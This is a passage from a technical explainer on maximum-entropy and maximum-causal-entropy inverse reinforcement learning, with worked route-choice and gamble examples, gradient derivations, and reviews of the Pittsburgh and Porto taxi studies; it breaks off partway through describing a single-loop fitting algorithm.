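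The fitted weights depend on the list of available routes. If the scenic motorway had been open all along, the same averages would give w = (0.41, −0.85), and scenery would count against a route, because half of the four routes are scenic but only 30% of the trips were. An observer who is wrong about what the expert could have done can therefore get even the sign of a preference wrong. If that road opened only after the ten trips, the observer should fit the weights on the original three routes and then apply them to all four, which predicts that the driver will take the new road 64% of the time.

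The model also cannot exactly fit a perfectly consistent expert, such as a driver who takes the motorway every day. Any finite weights give every path a positive probability, so the weight on motorways grows without limit as the fit improves.

### The multipliers as reward weights

The derivation introduced w only to enforce a constraint. To see why it behaves like a reward, hold w fixed and collect the terms of L that depend on P, leaving aside the requirement that probabilities add to one:

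w·Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) + entropy of P

The first term is the expected reward of an agent whose reward weights are w. The maximum-entropy distribution is therefore what an agent would follow if it maximised this reward plus a bonus for varying its behaviour. The ratio of two path probabilities also depends only on the difference in their rewards:

log [P(ζ) / P(ζ′)] = w·f(ζ) − w·f(ζ′)

Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path e (about 2.72) times as likely. The overall size of the weights therefore affects the predicted behaviour, which it doesn't for an optimal agent. Doubling the driver's weights would leave the motorway the best route but change the predicted shares from 60%, 30% and 10% to 78%, 20% and 2%.

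The multipliers also solve a statistical problem. Substituting the formula for P(ζ | w) into the entropy gives the dual function

g(w) = log Z(w) − w·μ̂

and minimising g over w gives the multipliers that satisfy the constraints. Now take m demonstrations and compute their average log-likelihood, which measures how probable the formula makes them:

(1/m) Σ_i log P(ζ_i | w) = w·μ̂ − log Z(w) = −g(w)

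The two functions differ only in sign. Maximising entropy subject to matched features therefore gives the same w as choosing the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. Since g is convex, a gradient method can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global. In the three-route example, the fitted weights bring g down to 0.90, the entropy of the driver's shares.

The likelihood view also allows rewards that are not linear in the features, such as those computed by a neural network. Gleave and Toyer point out that the entropy argument no longer applies in that case, though they report that the method still seems to work well in practice.

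### Why commit as little as possible?

Gleave and Toyer cite a justification from game theory for using Jaynes's principle, which spreads probability widely, to predict a driver's path. A forecaster announces probabilities P for the paths, and an opponent then picks the true distribution Q from all those with the observed feature expectations. The forecaster's loss is −Σ Q(ζ) log P(ζ), which is large when P gives low probability to paths that are likely under Q. The maximum-entropy forecast minimises the worst loss that the opponent can cause.

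For paths, the proof is short. Under the maximum-entropy forecast, log P(ζ) is w·f(ζ) − log Z, so the expected loss is log Z − w·μ̂ whichever Q the opponent picks. Any other forecast does worse when Q is the maximum-entropy distribution, because expected loss is lowest when the forecast equals the truth. In the four-route example, a forecaster who announces column C has an expected loss of 1.28 for any route shares that give average features of (0.6, 0.3). A forecaster who announces column A has an infinite loss if the driver ever takes the scenic motorway, because column A gives that route zero probability.

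This is a good argument for the forecast but a much weaker one for the weights, since the game never scores w. The argument also takes the list of paths as given, and the fitted weights depend on that list. Suppose a more detailed map shows the back road as two parallel streets with the same features. The driver and the feature expectations haven't changed, but the formula now divides the back road's 10% into two paths of 5% each, and the fitted weights rise from (1.79, 1.10) to (2.48, 1.79).

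Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a formulation that makes this choice visible. They look for the distribution closest to a reference q that still matches the features, where closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(ζ) log[P(ζ)/q(ζ)]. The same derivation then gives

P(ζ | w) ∝ q(ζ) exp(w·f(ζ))

If the reference q treats all paths alike, the model is the maximum-entropy model. A related method, relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, takes q from a baseline policy. In the parallel-streets example, a reference that gives each street half of the back road's share brings the weights back to (1.79, 1.10). The modeller has to choose the reference, even when that means counting every path once.

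### Reading the formula as a noisy expert

Many researchers instead use the same formula to describe how the expert acts. Gleave and Toyer describe the expert as maximising reward plus an entropy bonus, so that poor actions count as random mistakes. They consider this important for modelling people, who often act suboptimally in complex tasks. The model can also explain the driver's ten trips, which no non-zero weights can explain if every trip has to be optimal.

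The formula gives the same numbers whether it is read as a forecast or as a description of the expert, but only the second reading justifies treating w as what the driver values. As a forecast, the formula represents only what an observer knows after seeing the feature averages. The worst-case argument would still hold if the driver followed a fixed timetable, taking the scenic road on certain days. As a description of the expert, the formula assumes that mistakes happen at random and become exponentially rarer as the reward they lose increases. That assumption may be false. For example, a driver who prefers the scenic road but usually misses the turning, and so ends up on the motorway, will look like someone who prefers motorways.

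The performance guarantee does not depend on either reading, because a learner that samples routes from the fitted model matches the driver's feature expectations. The guarantee no longer holds if the learner instead plans optimally with w. For example, the best route under w = (1.79, 1.10) is the motorway. If the driver's true weights are (0.5, 1), always taking the motorway gives a reward of 0.5 per trip, while the driver averages 0.6.

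### A distribution over paths

The method produces a distribution over paths, but descriptions of it often get this wrong. Arora and Doshi introduce entropy methods as a way to obtain a distribution over potential reward functions, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* uses similar words. The equations that follow in both define a distribution over paths, and Arora and Doshi later describe it correctly. The confusion may have started with Ziebart and colleagues, who, when discussing applications, write of learning a distribution over driver preferences as well as over routes.

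The method returns one vector w. The probabilities in P(ζ | w) describe how behaviour varies if w is right, not how sure the observer should be of w. For example, the 10% share for the back road is the predicted chance that the driver takes it tomorrow. It isn't the probability that the driver prefers back roads.

A distribution over rewards requires a prior P(w) and Bayes's rule:

P(w | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | w) P(w)

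The maximum-entropy formula can serve as the likelihood in this rule, which may be another source of the confusion. Observing more trips by a driver with steady habits narrows the posterior over w, but the distribution over routes stays as spread out as the driver's habits are.

### Whole paths or one action at a time

Another common model applies an exponential to each action separately. It is a Boltzmann policy,

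P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q*(s, a))

where Q* is the Q-value under an optimal policy. Ramachandran and Amir used this model in their Bayesian method.

Ziebart and colleagues compare the two models on three equally rewarding paths from A to B. The road forks at A. One branch is path 3, and the other forks again into paths 1 and 2. The path model gives each path a probability of one third. The action model gives each branch at A 50%, because the best continuations of both are equally rewarding. Path 3 therefore gets 50%, and paths 1 and 2 get 25% each. Ziebart and colleagues add that the action model would give different probabilities for the return trip from B to A on the same roads.

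The action model has a problem called label bias, a term from work on conditional random fields, which are statistical models for labelling sequences. In the action model, a path competes only with alternatives at the same fork, and not with paths that split off earlier, so the best path may not be the most probable. For example, if paths 1 and 2 each have a reward of 0.5 and path 3 has a reward of zero, the action model assigns a probability of 38% to path 3 and 31% to each of the two better paths. The path model assigns 23% to path 3 and 38% to each of the others.

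The path model predicts that two thirds of the traffic will take the branch that forks again, because that branch contains two of the three paths. But if paths 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small park they pass, few drivers would be twice as likely to take that branch. This is the same double counting as in the parallel streets example. The action model avoids it here, but it would also give each path a third of the traffic if all three split at A.

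The path model is more plausible if the expert compares complete routes before setting off, and the action model is more plausible if the expert picks a good turning at each junction. Ziebart and colleagues found that the path model predicted routes somewhat better on held-out taxi trips. A practical advantage of the action model is that an ordinary planner can compute Q*.

The path model can also be written as a choice at each fork, but with different values for the branches. In the action model, a branch's value is the reward of its best continuation, which is 0 for the branch leading to paths 1 and 2. In the path model, it is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the rewards of all its continuations, which for the same branch is log(e⁰ + e⁰) = 0.69. Choosing in proportion to the exponentials of the path model's values gives this branch a probability of 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds.

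### When chance affects the path

If actions have random outcomes, a path records luck as well as choice. In their 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues began with a model that imagines drawing in advance the outcome of every action in every state. Given one such draw, the world is deterministic and the earlier formula applies, so the model averages the formula over all draws. Since this average is usually too expensive to compute, they assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same for every draw. The approximation is

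P(ζ | w) ≈ exp(w·f(ζ)) · Π_t P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) / Z(w)

The probability of a first action is the sum over all paths that start with it.

Suppose an agent chooses between a sure reward of 1 and an even chance of 2 or 0. The sure option contributes e¹ = 2.72 to the sum, and the gamble contributes ½e² + ½e⁰ = 4.19. Under the approximation, the agent therefore gambles with probability 4.19/6.91 = 0.61, although the two options are worth the same on average. The exponential overweights the good outcome, and the error grows quickly with the stakes. If the gamble paid 10 or −10 instead, the agent would choose it with probability above 0.999, even though its average reward would be 0.

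The approximation's path probabilities for the original gamble are also impossible. It gives 39% to the sure reward, 53% to winning and 7% to losing, but even an agent that always gambled on a fair coin would win only half the time. Gleave and Toyer point out that if a transition happens with a small probability ε, no policy can make a path through it more likely than ε, while the approximation can give such a path a probability arbitrarily close to 1 if its reward is high enough. In their example, a shortcut leads with equal chance to a reward of 1 or −100, and a longer route reaches the reward of 1 for certain. If future rewards are discounted heavily enough, the approximation favours the shortcut, since the outcome of −100 adds almost nothing to the sum.

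Averaging over draws, as the 2008 paper first proposed, has a related defect. In the original gamble, the agent gambles 73% of the time when the coin will land well and 27% of the time when it will not. The agent's choice therefore depends on a toss that has not happened yet, even though the average rate of 50% looks right.

The error also affects the inferred weights. Suppose an observer watches this agent choose, using payoff as the only feature. Both options have an expected payoff of 1, so the agent's average payoff is 1 however often it gambles, and the observer can't learn from its choices how much it values payoff. The approximation still gives w = 0, because that is the only weight at which it predicts an expected payoff of 1.

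Snoswell and colleagues call the 2008 argument for random environments heuristic and derive the resulting formula rigorously. Their reference distribution q(ζ) is the product of the transition probabilities and the probability of the starting state, and they minimise the divergence from it subject to matched features. The formula above is the exact solution to this problem. However, the minimisation penalises departures from the real transition probabilities without forbidding them, so the solution can change the odds of the coin. Snoswell and colleagues suggest reading the result as a policy that may change over time, but this cannot be right for the gamble, because no policy wins it 53% of the time.

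### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, solved the problem by maximising only the entropy of the agent's choices. The entropy of a whole path also includes entropy from the environment's random transitions, which Osa and colleagues call bonus entropy. Maximising that part too rewards an agent for seeking out randomness. With all reward weights at zero, a policy that maximised the entropy of whole paths would take the gamble two thirds of the time, because the coin adds entropy.

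Causal entropy keeps only the part from the agent's choices. With Gleave and Toyer's discounting, it is

H(π) = E[ −Σ_t γ^t log π(a_t | s_t) ]

"Causal" means that an action can depend on states and actions that have already occurred, but not on later states. The ordinary conditional entropy of actions given states conditions on the entire sequence of states, so it would use the result of the coin toss to predict the decision to toss it.

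The new problem is to find the policy with the highest causal entropy among those whose feature expectations match the expert's, while the transition probabilities stay fixed. As before, w is the vector of multipliers on the features. For a given w, the policy has to maximise

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( w·φ(s_t, a_t) − log π(a_t | s_t) ) ]

which is expected reward plus causal entropy. Gleave and Toyer solve this by setting derivatives to zero for all times at once. Working backwards from the last step gives the same answer.

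At the last step nothing follows, so let Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a). In each state the agent chooses probabilities π(a | s), adding up to one, to maximise

Σ_a π(a | s) [ Q(s, a) − log π(a | s) ]

With a multiplier λ for the sum of the probabilities, the derivative condition is Q(s, a) − log π(a | s) − 1 + λ = 0. So π(a | s) is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), and dividing by the total gives

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) ), where V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

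Substituting this policy back makes the bracketed expression equal V(s) for every action, so V(s) is the largest sum of reward and entropy that the agent can get from state s.

One step earlier, the agent faces the same problem, except that an action now also leads to a state with a known value. That gives the soft Bellman equations:

Q_soft(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = log Σ_a exp( Q_soft(s, a) )

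Repeating this back to the first time step gives the whole policy, π(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)). With a finite horizon, the values and the policy may differ between time steps. Replacing the logarithm of summed exponentials with a maximum gives the usual equations for an optimal policy. The logarithm of summed exponentials exceeds the maximum by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. For the driver, V_soft is log 10 = 2.30, the sum of an expected reward of 1.40 and an entropy of 0.90. Gleave and Toyer think the close resemblance to ordinary planning "somewhat" justifies reading w as reward weights, a hedge that seems about right.

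The exponent now contains the gamble's average reward. Q_soft is 1 for the sure reward and ½·2 + ½·0 = 1 for the gamble, so the agent chooses each with probability 0.5. If the gamble's outcomes are 10 and −10 instead, its Q_soft is 0 and the probability of gambling falls to 0.27.

If payoff is the only feature, no value of w fits an expert who takes the sure reward nine times out of ten instead of half the time. Adding a second feature for coming away with nothing, with a weight of −4.39, lets the model fit this expert. The model has no separate parameter for attitude to risk, so the features have to express it.

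### How the two entropies are related

When every action has a certain outcome, the causal model reduces to the path model. Without discounting, the probability of a path is the product of exp(Q_soft − V_soft) over its steps. Each Q_soft is the reward at that step plus the next state's V_soft, so the intermediate values cancel and leave

P(ζ | w) = exp( w·f(ζ) − V_soft(s₀) )

This is the 2008 formula with Z = exp(V_soft(s₀)). *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) likewise describes the two models as identical in deterministic environments. With discounting, the cancellation requires raising the probability of the action at time t to the power γ^t, and Gleave and Toyer note that the result is not a proper probability distribution.

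Whether the causal problem is convex depends on which quantities are treated as unknowns, which explains why sources appear to disagree. Convexity matters because it rules out local optima that are not global. Gleave and Toyer write that the problem is not convex in general. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023) reports that maximising causal entropy can be posed as a convex problem, whereas maximising the entropy of whole paths is nonconvex even in Markov decision processes. If the unknowns are the action probabilities in each state, the chance of reaching a later state is a product of several unknowns, so the feature constraints are not linear. Ziebart and colleagues instead use the probabilities of whole action sequences, given the states revealed along the way, and the expected features are linear in these probabilities.

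The 2010 paper also extends the worst-case argument to random environments. Among policies that predict each action only from what has happened so far, the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case loss, given the transition probabilities and the feature expectations. Ziebart and colleagues show that their earlier approach, which averages over future states, lacks this guarantee. Their proof assumes that some policy can achieve the expert's feature expectations and that the fitted policy gives every action a positive probability.

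Random outcomes can also make feature matching and maximum likelihood give different results. Gleave and Toyer show that matching features and maximising the likelihood of the expert's actions give the same w when the transitions in the demonstrations occur at their true frequencies. A small sample rarely satisfies this exactly. Suppose an agent takes the original gamble five times out of ten and wins four times. Its average payoff is 1.3, which no policy can achieve in the long run, so an exact match is impossible. But the likelihood of its ten choices is the same for every w, which correctly shows that they contain no information about the weight on payoff.

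Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal model on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances. They took a controller that was optimal for hovering, added noise to its actions, and recorded five demonstrations of 100 time steps each. They then learned one cost function with maximum margin planning and another with maximum causal entropy, and computed the optimal controller for each. The maximum margin controller performed poorly under the true cost, because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The maximum causal entropy controller was at least as good as the demonstrations and often better.

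Ziebart and colleagues attribute the improvement to the problem's quadratic costs. With such costs, the fitted policy is an optimal controller plus random noise, and removing the noise can only lower the cost. The three-route example lacks this structure, which is why planning with the fitted weights can do worse than the driver. The test also favoured the model, because the demonstrations came from an optimal controller with random errors, which is nearly what the model assumes about an expert.

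## Computing the gradient and fitting the weights

With three routes and two features, the maximum-entropy weights follow directly from the ratios of trips. A road network has too many routes to list, and many share roads, so this shortcut isn't available. The usual approach is to start from a guess for w and keep moving it in the direction that makes the demonstrations more probable.

### The gradient and the Hessian

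The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

ℓ(w) = w·μ̂ − log Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·f(ζ))

The derivative of the first term is μ̂. For the second, the chain rule gives

∂ log Z / ∂w_i = (1/Z) Σ f_i(ζ) exp(w·f(ζ)) = Σ P(ζ | w) f_i(ζ)

which is the average of feature i over paths drawn from the model. If E_w stands for such an average, the gradient is

∇ℓ(w) = μ̂ − E_w[f(ζ)]

The weight on a feature should rise if the expert collects more of it than the model predicts, and fall if the expert collects less. The gradient is zero when the two amounts match.

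For the driver, weights of zero make all three routes equally likely, so the model's feature expectations are (0.333, 0.333). The driver's are (0.6, 0.3), so the gradient is (0.267, −0.033). The first step therefore lowers the weight on scenery, even though its final value is 1.10. With a step of size 1, the new weights are (0.267, −0.033). The motorway's predicted share rises and the other two fall, with the scenic road's dropping to 29.6%. That is below the observed 30%, so the weight on scenery starts to rise. The weights converge to w = (ln 6, ln 3) = (1.79, 1.10), where the predicted shares are 60%, 30% and 10%.

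Differentiating once more gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

∂²ℓ / ∂w_i ∂w_j = −( E_w[f_i f_j] − E_w[f_i] E_w[f_j] )

The matrix of second derivatives of ℓ is minus the covariance matrix of the path features, so the second derivative along any direction v is minus the variance of v·f(ζ). A variance is never negative, so ℓ is concave and any peak a gradient method finds is a global maximum. (Ziebart and colleagues call the function convex, which is true of its negative.) If some combination of features has the same total on every path, its variance is zero and ℓ is flat in that direction, so the data cannot determine the weights in that direction.

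The Hessian also allows larger steps. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which at w = 0 has 2/9 on the diagonal and −1/9 elsewhere. The first Newton step goes to (1.5, 0.6), the second to (1.75, 1.07) and the third to (1.79, 1.10). The first step already raises the weight on scenery, because the negative covariance accounts for the trips that a higher weight on motorways will draw away from the scenic road. The matrix is small with 22 features but would be unmanageable with a neural network's millions of parameters.

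### Is the causal likelihood concave?

The maximum causal entropy model has a similar objective. If the transitions in the data occur at their true frequencies, then, apart from a constant,

ℓ(w) = w·μ̂ − E[ V_soft(s₀) ]

Gleave and Toyer differentiate V_soft one step at a time. The gradient of V_soft in a state is the gradient of Q_soft averaged over the policy's actions. Applying this step repeatedly until the end of the path gives the policy's expected discounted features. The gradient of ℓ is again the expert's feature expectations minus the model's.

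We can show that ℓ is concave by working backwards from the last time step, where Q_soft is linear in w. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials of convex functions is convex, and so is an average of convex functions over next states, so V_soft is convex at every earlier step and ℓ is concave. For discounted problems with no final step, *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) proves that maximum likelihood is the dual of maximum causal entropy when the reward is linear in the features, so any point where the gradient is zero is a global optimum.

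Unlike the path model's Hessian, this one includes only the variation in features that comes from the agent's choices. If the agent chooses between a sure payoff of 1 and an even chance of 2 or 0, both options have an expected payoff of 1, so the Hessian is zero even though the gamble's payoff varies.

In a small sample from a random environment, the likelihood of the observed actions may not be concave. The states that happened to follow each action differ from the average, which adds a difference of two convex functions to the likelihood. A researcher can keep the objective concave by fitting the averaged features instead, but if the sample was lucky, there may be no policy whose feature expectations match them. In a footnote to their 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues suggest reducing this kind of sampling noise by fitting the model, running the resulting policy in the environment to get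 better feature estimates, and fitting again, though they concede that the likelihood for this procedure isn't concave.

### Two passes instead of a list of paths

Computing the gradient requires the model's average features, which are a sum over all paths. An agent that chooses among four moves at each of 20 steps has about a trillion possible paths. But the average depends only on how often the agent takes each action in each state under the model, and two passes over the states can compute those frequencies.

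Assume first that actions have certain outcomes and that there is no discounting. Let Z(s) be the sum, over all ways of finishing the journey from state s, of the exponential of the remaining reward. The backward pass starts with Z = 1 at the destination and works back, where s′ is the state that action a leads to:

Z(s, a) = exp(w·φ(s, a)) · Z(s′)

Z(s) = Σ_a Z(s, a)

The probability of action a in state s is then π(a | s) = Z(s, a) / Z(s), the fraction of the total that belongs to paths beginning with a. The forward pass starts from the distribution over starting states, D₀, and moves it along:

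D_{t+1}(s′) = Σ_{s,a} D_t(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

D_t(s) is the probability of being in state s at time t. E_w[f(ζ)] is the sum of D_t(s) π(a | s) φ(s, a) over states, actions and times.

Suppose the driver chooses between taking the motorway and driving on at a first junction, then between the scenic road and the back road at a second. With w = (ln 6, ln 3), the backward pass gives 3 + 1 = 4 at the second junction and 6 + 4 = 10 at the first. The driver therefore takes the motorway with probability 6/10 and, after driving on, the scenic road with probability 3/4. In the forward pass, 0.4 of the trips reach the second junction and 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.3 take the scenic road. The gradient is zero, as expected.

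On a grid of 100 cells with four possible moves from each, a pass over 20 steps takes only about 8,000 small updates. When journeys have no time limit, Ziebart and colleagues approximate by running the backward pass for a large fixed number of steps.

For maximum causal entropy, the soft Bellman equations replace the backward pass and the forward pass stays the same. In a deterministic environment without discounting, V_soft(s) equals log Z(s). Working with logarithms is also safer in practice, because double-precision arithmetic overflows at exp(710), which a long path with positive rewards can easily reach. Snoswell and colleagues avoid overflow by subtracting the largest exponent before taking exponentials and adding it back afterwards.

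The backward pass can also help predict where a driver is going. Suppose a driver has gone from A to B. Ziebart and colleagues hold the weights fixed and apply Bayes's rule to the possible destinations. They multiply the prior probability of each destination by the sum of exponentiated rewards over all routes from B to that destination, divided by the same sum for routes from A. If the driver has headed west, this ratio is small for destinations in the east, since few good routes there begin by going west.

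### Step sizes, shrinkage and uncertain features

Plain gradient ascent updates w to w + α∇ℓ(w), and the curvature of ℓ limits how large the step size α can be. At the driver's optimum, the curvature is 0.41 in the steepest direction and 0.04 in the flattest. With a step size above 2/0.41, or about 4.9, each update would overshoot the optimum in the steepest direction by more than the last. A step size of 1 avoids this, but it removes only about 4% of the remaining error per step in the flattest direction.

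The flattest direction raises or lowers both weights together, which mainly changes the share of trips that take the back road. It is flat because the driver took the back road only once. One more back-road trip would lower the fitted weights from (1.79, 1.10) to (1.10, 0.41). Snoswell and colleagues use L-BFGS-B, a standard routine that estimates curvature from successive gradients, so the user doesn't have to choose a fixed step size.

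Ziebart and colleagues instead used exponentiated gradient, which multiplies each weight by exp(α·g_i), where g_i is its entry in the gradient. For example, from weights of (1, 1) the driver's gradient is (0.18, −0.12), and a step with α = 1 gives (1.19, 0.88). A weight never changes sign under this rule, so a modeller who doesn't know the sign has to include both the feature and its negative. Small weights also change slowly, so if a feature contributes little and its weight starts near zero, the weight tends to stay there. Ziebart and colleagues note that this works like an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each weight.

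An L1 penalty can also come from admitting that μ̂ is only an estimate. Ziebart and colleagues cite a 2006 result by Dudík and Schapire, and Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply it in full. They require the model to match each feature only to within a tolerance ε_i. Working through the Lagrange multipliers as before then gives

maximise w·μ̂ − log Z(w) − Σ_i ε_i |w_i|

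The penalty on a feature's weight is larger when the feature's average is less certain. Boularias and colleagues set the tolerances with Hoeffding's inequality, so they shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of demonstrations.

With both tolerances at 0.15, the typical sampling error in the driver's shares after ten trips, the fitted weights are (0.49, 0). The model predicts 45% of trips on the motorway and splits the rest equally between the scenic route and the back road, because the difference between three scenic trips and one back-road trip is well within sampling error. After 10,000 trips with the same shares, the typical error is about 0.005 and the weights are (1.69, 0.99). Unlike the plain method, the penalised method therefore gives different weights for ten trips and 10,000. But it still returns only one weight vector, and a weight of zero on scenery could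 mean either that the driver doesn't care about it or that there are too few trips to tell.

Ziebart and colleagues add that the number of demonstrations needed for accurate feature averages grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. They say that the margin methods and the models that normalise one action at a time rely on techniques for which the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to the number of features.

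### Why the published passes are approximate

Snoswell and colleagues describe the algorithm in the 2008 paper and its 2010 revision as approximate, and report that Ziebart confirmed this in correspondence. The problem appears when actions have random outcomes. The backward pass uses the 2008 formula, which raises the probability of favourable outcomes, but the forward pass uses the real transition probabilities. The resulting visit counts therefore don't match the distribution whose likelihood the method is trying to maximise.

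In the extreme case their proof uses, every action leads to every state with equal probability, and the starting state is uniformly random. The published forward pass then predicts equal visits to all states whatever the rewards are, while the path formula makes visits to rewarding states more likely.

In the gamble, with a weight of 1 on payoff, the path formula inflates the chance of winning and gives an average payoff of 1.46. The published passes also give the sure payoff a 39% chance, but they split the remaining 61% evenly between winning and losing, for an average of 1. For an agent that averaged 1, the exact gradient is −0.46, but the published passes give 0.

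The exact gradient isn't obviously better here, since the agent's choices contain no information about the weight on payoff, and the published gradient is correctly zero at every weight. But both versions give wrong results if the agent wins four gambles out of five and averages 1.3 over ten choices. The published gradient is then 0.3 at every weight, so the weight grows without limit. The exact method settles at 0.62 because it treats good luck as evidence of a preference.

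The exact algorithm splits each path into three parts. Let α_t(s) be the total weight of all path beginnings that reach s at time t, and let β(s′) be the total weight of all permitted path endings from s′. Without discounting, the probability of moving from s to s′ by action a at time t is

α_t(s) · P(s′ | s, a) · exp(r(s, a)) · β(s′) / Z

Here both the beginning and the ending include the effect of rewards on probability, as the formula requires. The algorithm also accepts discounted rewards, rewards on transitions, and demonstrations of different lengths.

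Paths of different lengths take more computation to handle, because the number of steps remaining depends on the total length of the path. The basic algorithm takes time proportional to L², where L is the length of the longest demonstration. Snoswell and colleagues remove one factor of L by adding a dummy state with no reward, where shorter paths remain until they reach length L. In their timings, this made the algorithm about 10 times faster on a 4 by 4 grid and about 100 times faster on an 8 by 8 grid.

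The comparison used FrozenLake, a standard test problem in which an agent crosses a 4 by 4 grid of slippery ice with holes in it. Each algorithm learned from 50 demonstrations by an optimal agent, and the test was repeated 50 times. Policy loss here is summed over all starting states and reported with 90% confidence intervals.

| Algorithm | Policy loss | Log-likelihood of the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
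| 2008 passes | 634.0 ± 0.0 | −336 ± 31.2 |
| 2010 passes | 596.7 ± 3.9 | −365 ± 33.0 |
| Exact | 55.2 ± 18.3 | −133 ± 7.78 |

The improvement is large, but it comes from one small and very slippery environment. The optimal agent reaches the goal only about 82% of the time, and the exact algorithm's policy loss fell to zero with more demonstrations only after Snoswell and colleagues removed the failed attempts. This is consistent with the gamble, since the path formula treats failures caused by slipping as choices. Removing the failed attempts requires the observer to know what counts as success, which is part of what the method is supposed to infer.

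### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and Porto

Ziebart and colleagues developed the path model to predict drivers' routes. They collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in and around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The traces were fitted to a road map, with its more than 300,000 road segments as states and the more than 900,000 turns between them as actions. Ziebart and colleagues then split the traces wherever a taxi stopped for long enough, which gave about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of these as too short, too roundabout or too noisy, trained the model on a fifth of the rest and tested it on the remaining 7,403.

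The 22 features were the miles driven on each category of road, by type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind, from straight on to hard left. Each destination makes a different decision problem, but Ziebart and colleagues assumed one set of weights applied to all of them. They also fitted the model over a fixed class of reasonably good paths, instead of all possible paths, to save time and limit the role of loops.

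They then gave each model the start and end of a test trip and compared its predicted route with the one the driver took.

| Model | Average distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action model, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
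| Action model, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The two action-model rows use the same weights. One uses the model's most probable path, and the other ignores the probabilities and plans the route with the highest total reward. Ziebart and colleagues report that the maximum-entropy model's lead is statistically significant on every measure. On the 90% measure, the lead is about 190 trips over the action model's most probable path and about 475 over maximum margin planning.

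The difference in log-probability means a typical trip is about 2.9 times as likely under the path model as under the action model. The paper is inconsistent about whether this column covers the training or test trips. The other models predict a route without giving it a probability.

Even the best model missed the 90% mark on 47% of trips. The study also tests only prediction, since nobody knows the taxi drivers' true weights. The learned costs are easy to interpret, though. Ziebart and colleagues converted them to seconds by assuming a motorway speed of 65 miles per hour. Each extra road segment adds 1.4 seconds to a route's cost, on top of the segment's other features, which discourages routes made of many short streets.

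Snoswell and colleagues ran a similar study on taxis in Porto, with 292,604 road segments, 14 features, 13,551 training trips and 5,808 test trips. Training one model took about eight hours on a 24-core machine. Their exact algorithm predicted routes better than always choosing the shortest path did. The 2008 algorithm and a model with random weights both did far worse than the shortest path. This is hard to reconcile with the Pittsburgh results, where the 2008 method performed best. The proofs of inexactness rely on random transitions, and driving in the Porto model has none. The difference may come from Porto's random starting points, its wide range of trip lengths, or the lack of Pittsburgh's restriction to reasonable paths.

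### Fitting without a model of the environment

Both passes need the transition probabilities, and both visit every state. A robot arm has infinitely many states, and its designers may not know exactly how it will respond to a command.

Boularias and colleagues replace the passes with samples. They run some known policy, such as random actions, and record N trajectories. For each trajectory τ they compute

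weight(τ) = [ U(τ) / π(τ) ] · exp(w·f(τ))

where π(τ) is the probability of the actions in τ under the policy that produced the samples, and U(τ) is their probability under the baseline policy that serves as the model's reference. The model's feature expectations are then approximately the weighted average of f(τ). This technique is importance sampling. In principle each weight should also include the probability of the transitions in τ, but the same factor appears in the model and in the sampling distribution, so it cancels. The learner never has to know it.

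For example, suppose the learner samples 30 of the driver's routes at random and gets 12 motorways, 8 scenic roads and 10 back roads. At w = (ln 6, ln 3), the weighted totals are 72, 24 and 10, so the estimated shares are 68%, 23% and 9%. The correct shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, so the estimated gradient is (−0.08, 0.07) at a point where the true gradient is zero. More samples reduce this error. But in a long task, random actions may almost never produce a good trajectory, so a few samples with very large weights determine the estimate.

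Boularias and colleagues tested the sampling method on a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states and on a 50-by-50 grid, with ten demonstrations for each. The maximum-entropy method they compared it with had to learn the transition probabilities from the same kind of samples. On the racetrack, both methods found a reward close to the true one. On the grid, the maximum-entropy method never learned that the goal was valuable and earned an average reward of zero, while the sampling method found a reward similar to the expert's from ten random trajectories. Boularias and colleagues attribute this failure to the maximum-entropy method's inaccurate transition model, since each trajectory started in a random cell. The result favours sampling over using a badly estimated model, but it doesn't show how sampling would compare with the exact passes on a known model.

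Guided cost learning (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) deals with the shortage of good samples by alternating between improving the reward, which can be a neural network, and training the sampling policy to do well on that reward. As the reward improves, more of the samples come from the region that matters. Gleave and Toyer report that it has scaled to simulated robots with continuous movements. They describe it as an approximation to the path model, so it suits environments that are unknown but deterministic.

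### One loop instead of two

Fitting the weights normally involves two nested loops. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) describes them as a contest in which the outer loop changes the reward to widen the gap between the expert's return and the learner's, and the inner loop trains the learner to close it. The inner loop is a quick backward pass when there are a few hundred states, but for a simulated robot it is a full reinforcement learning run at every gradient step.

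Zeng and colleagues do not wait for the inner loop to finish. Each iteration of their algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute the soft Q-values of the current policy under the current reward, and let the new policy choose actions in proportion to their exponentials.
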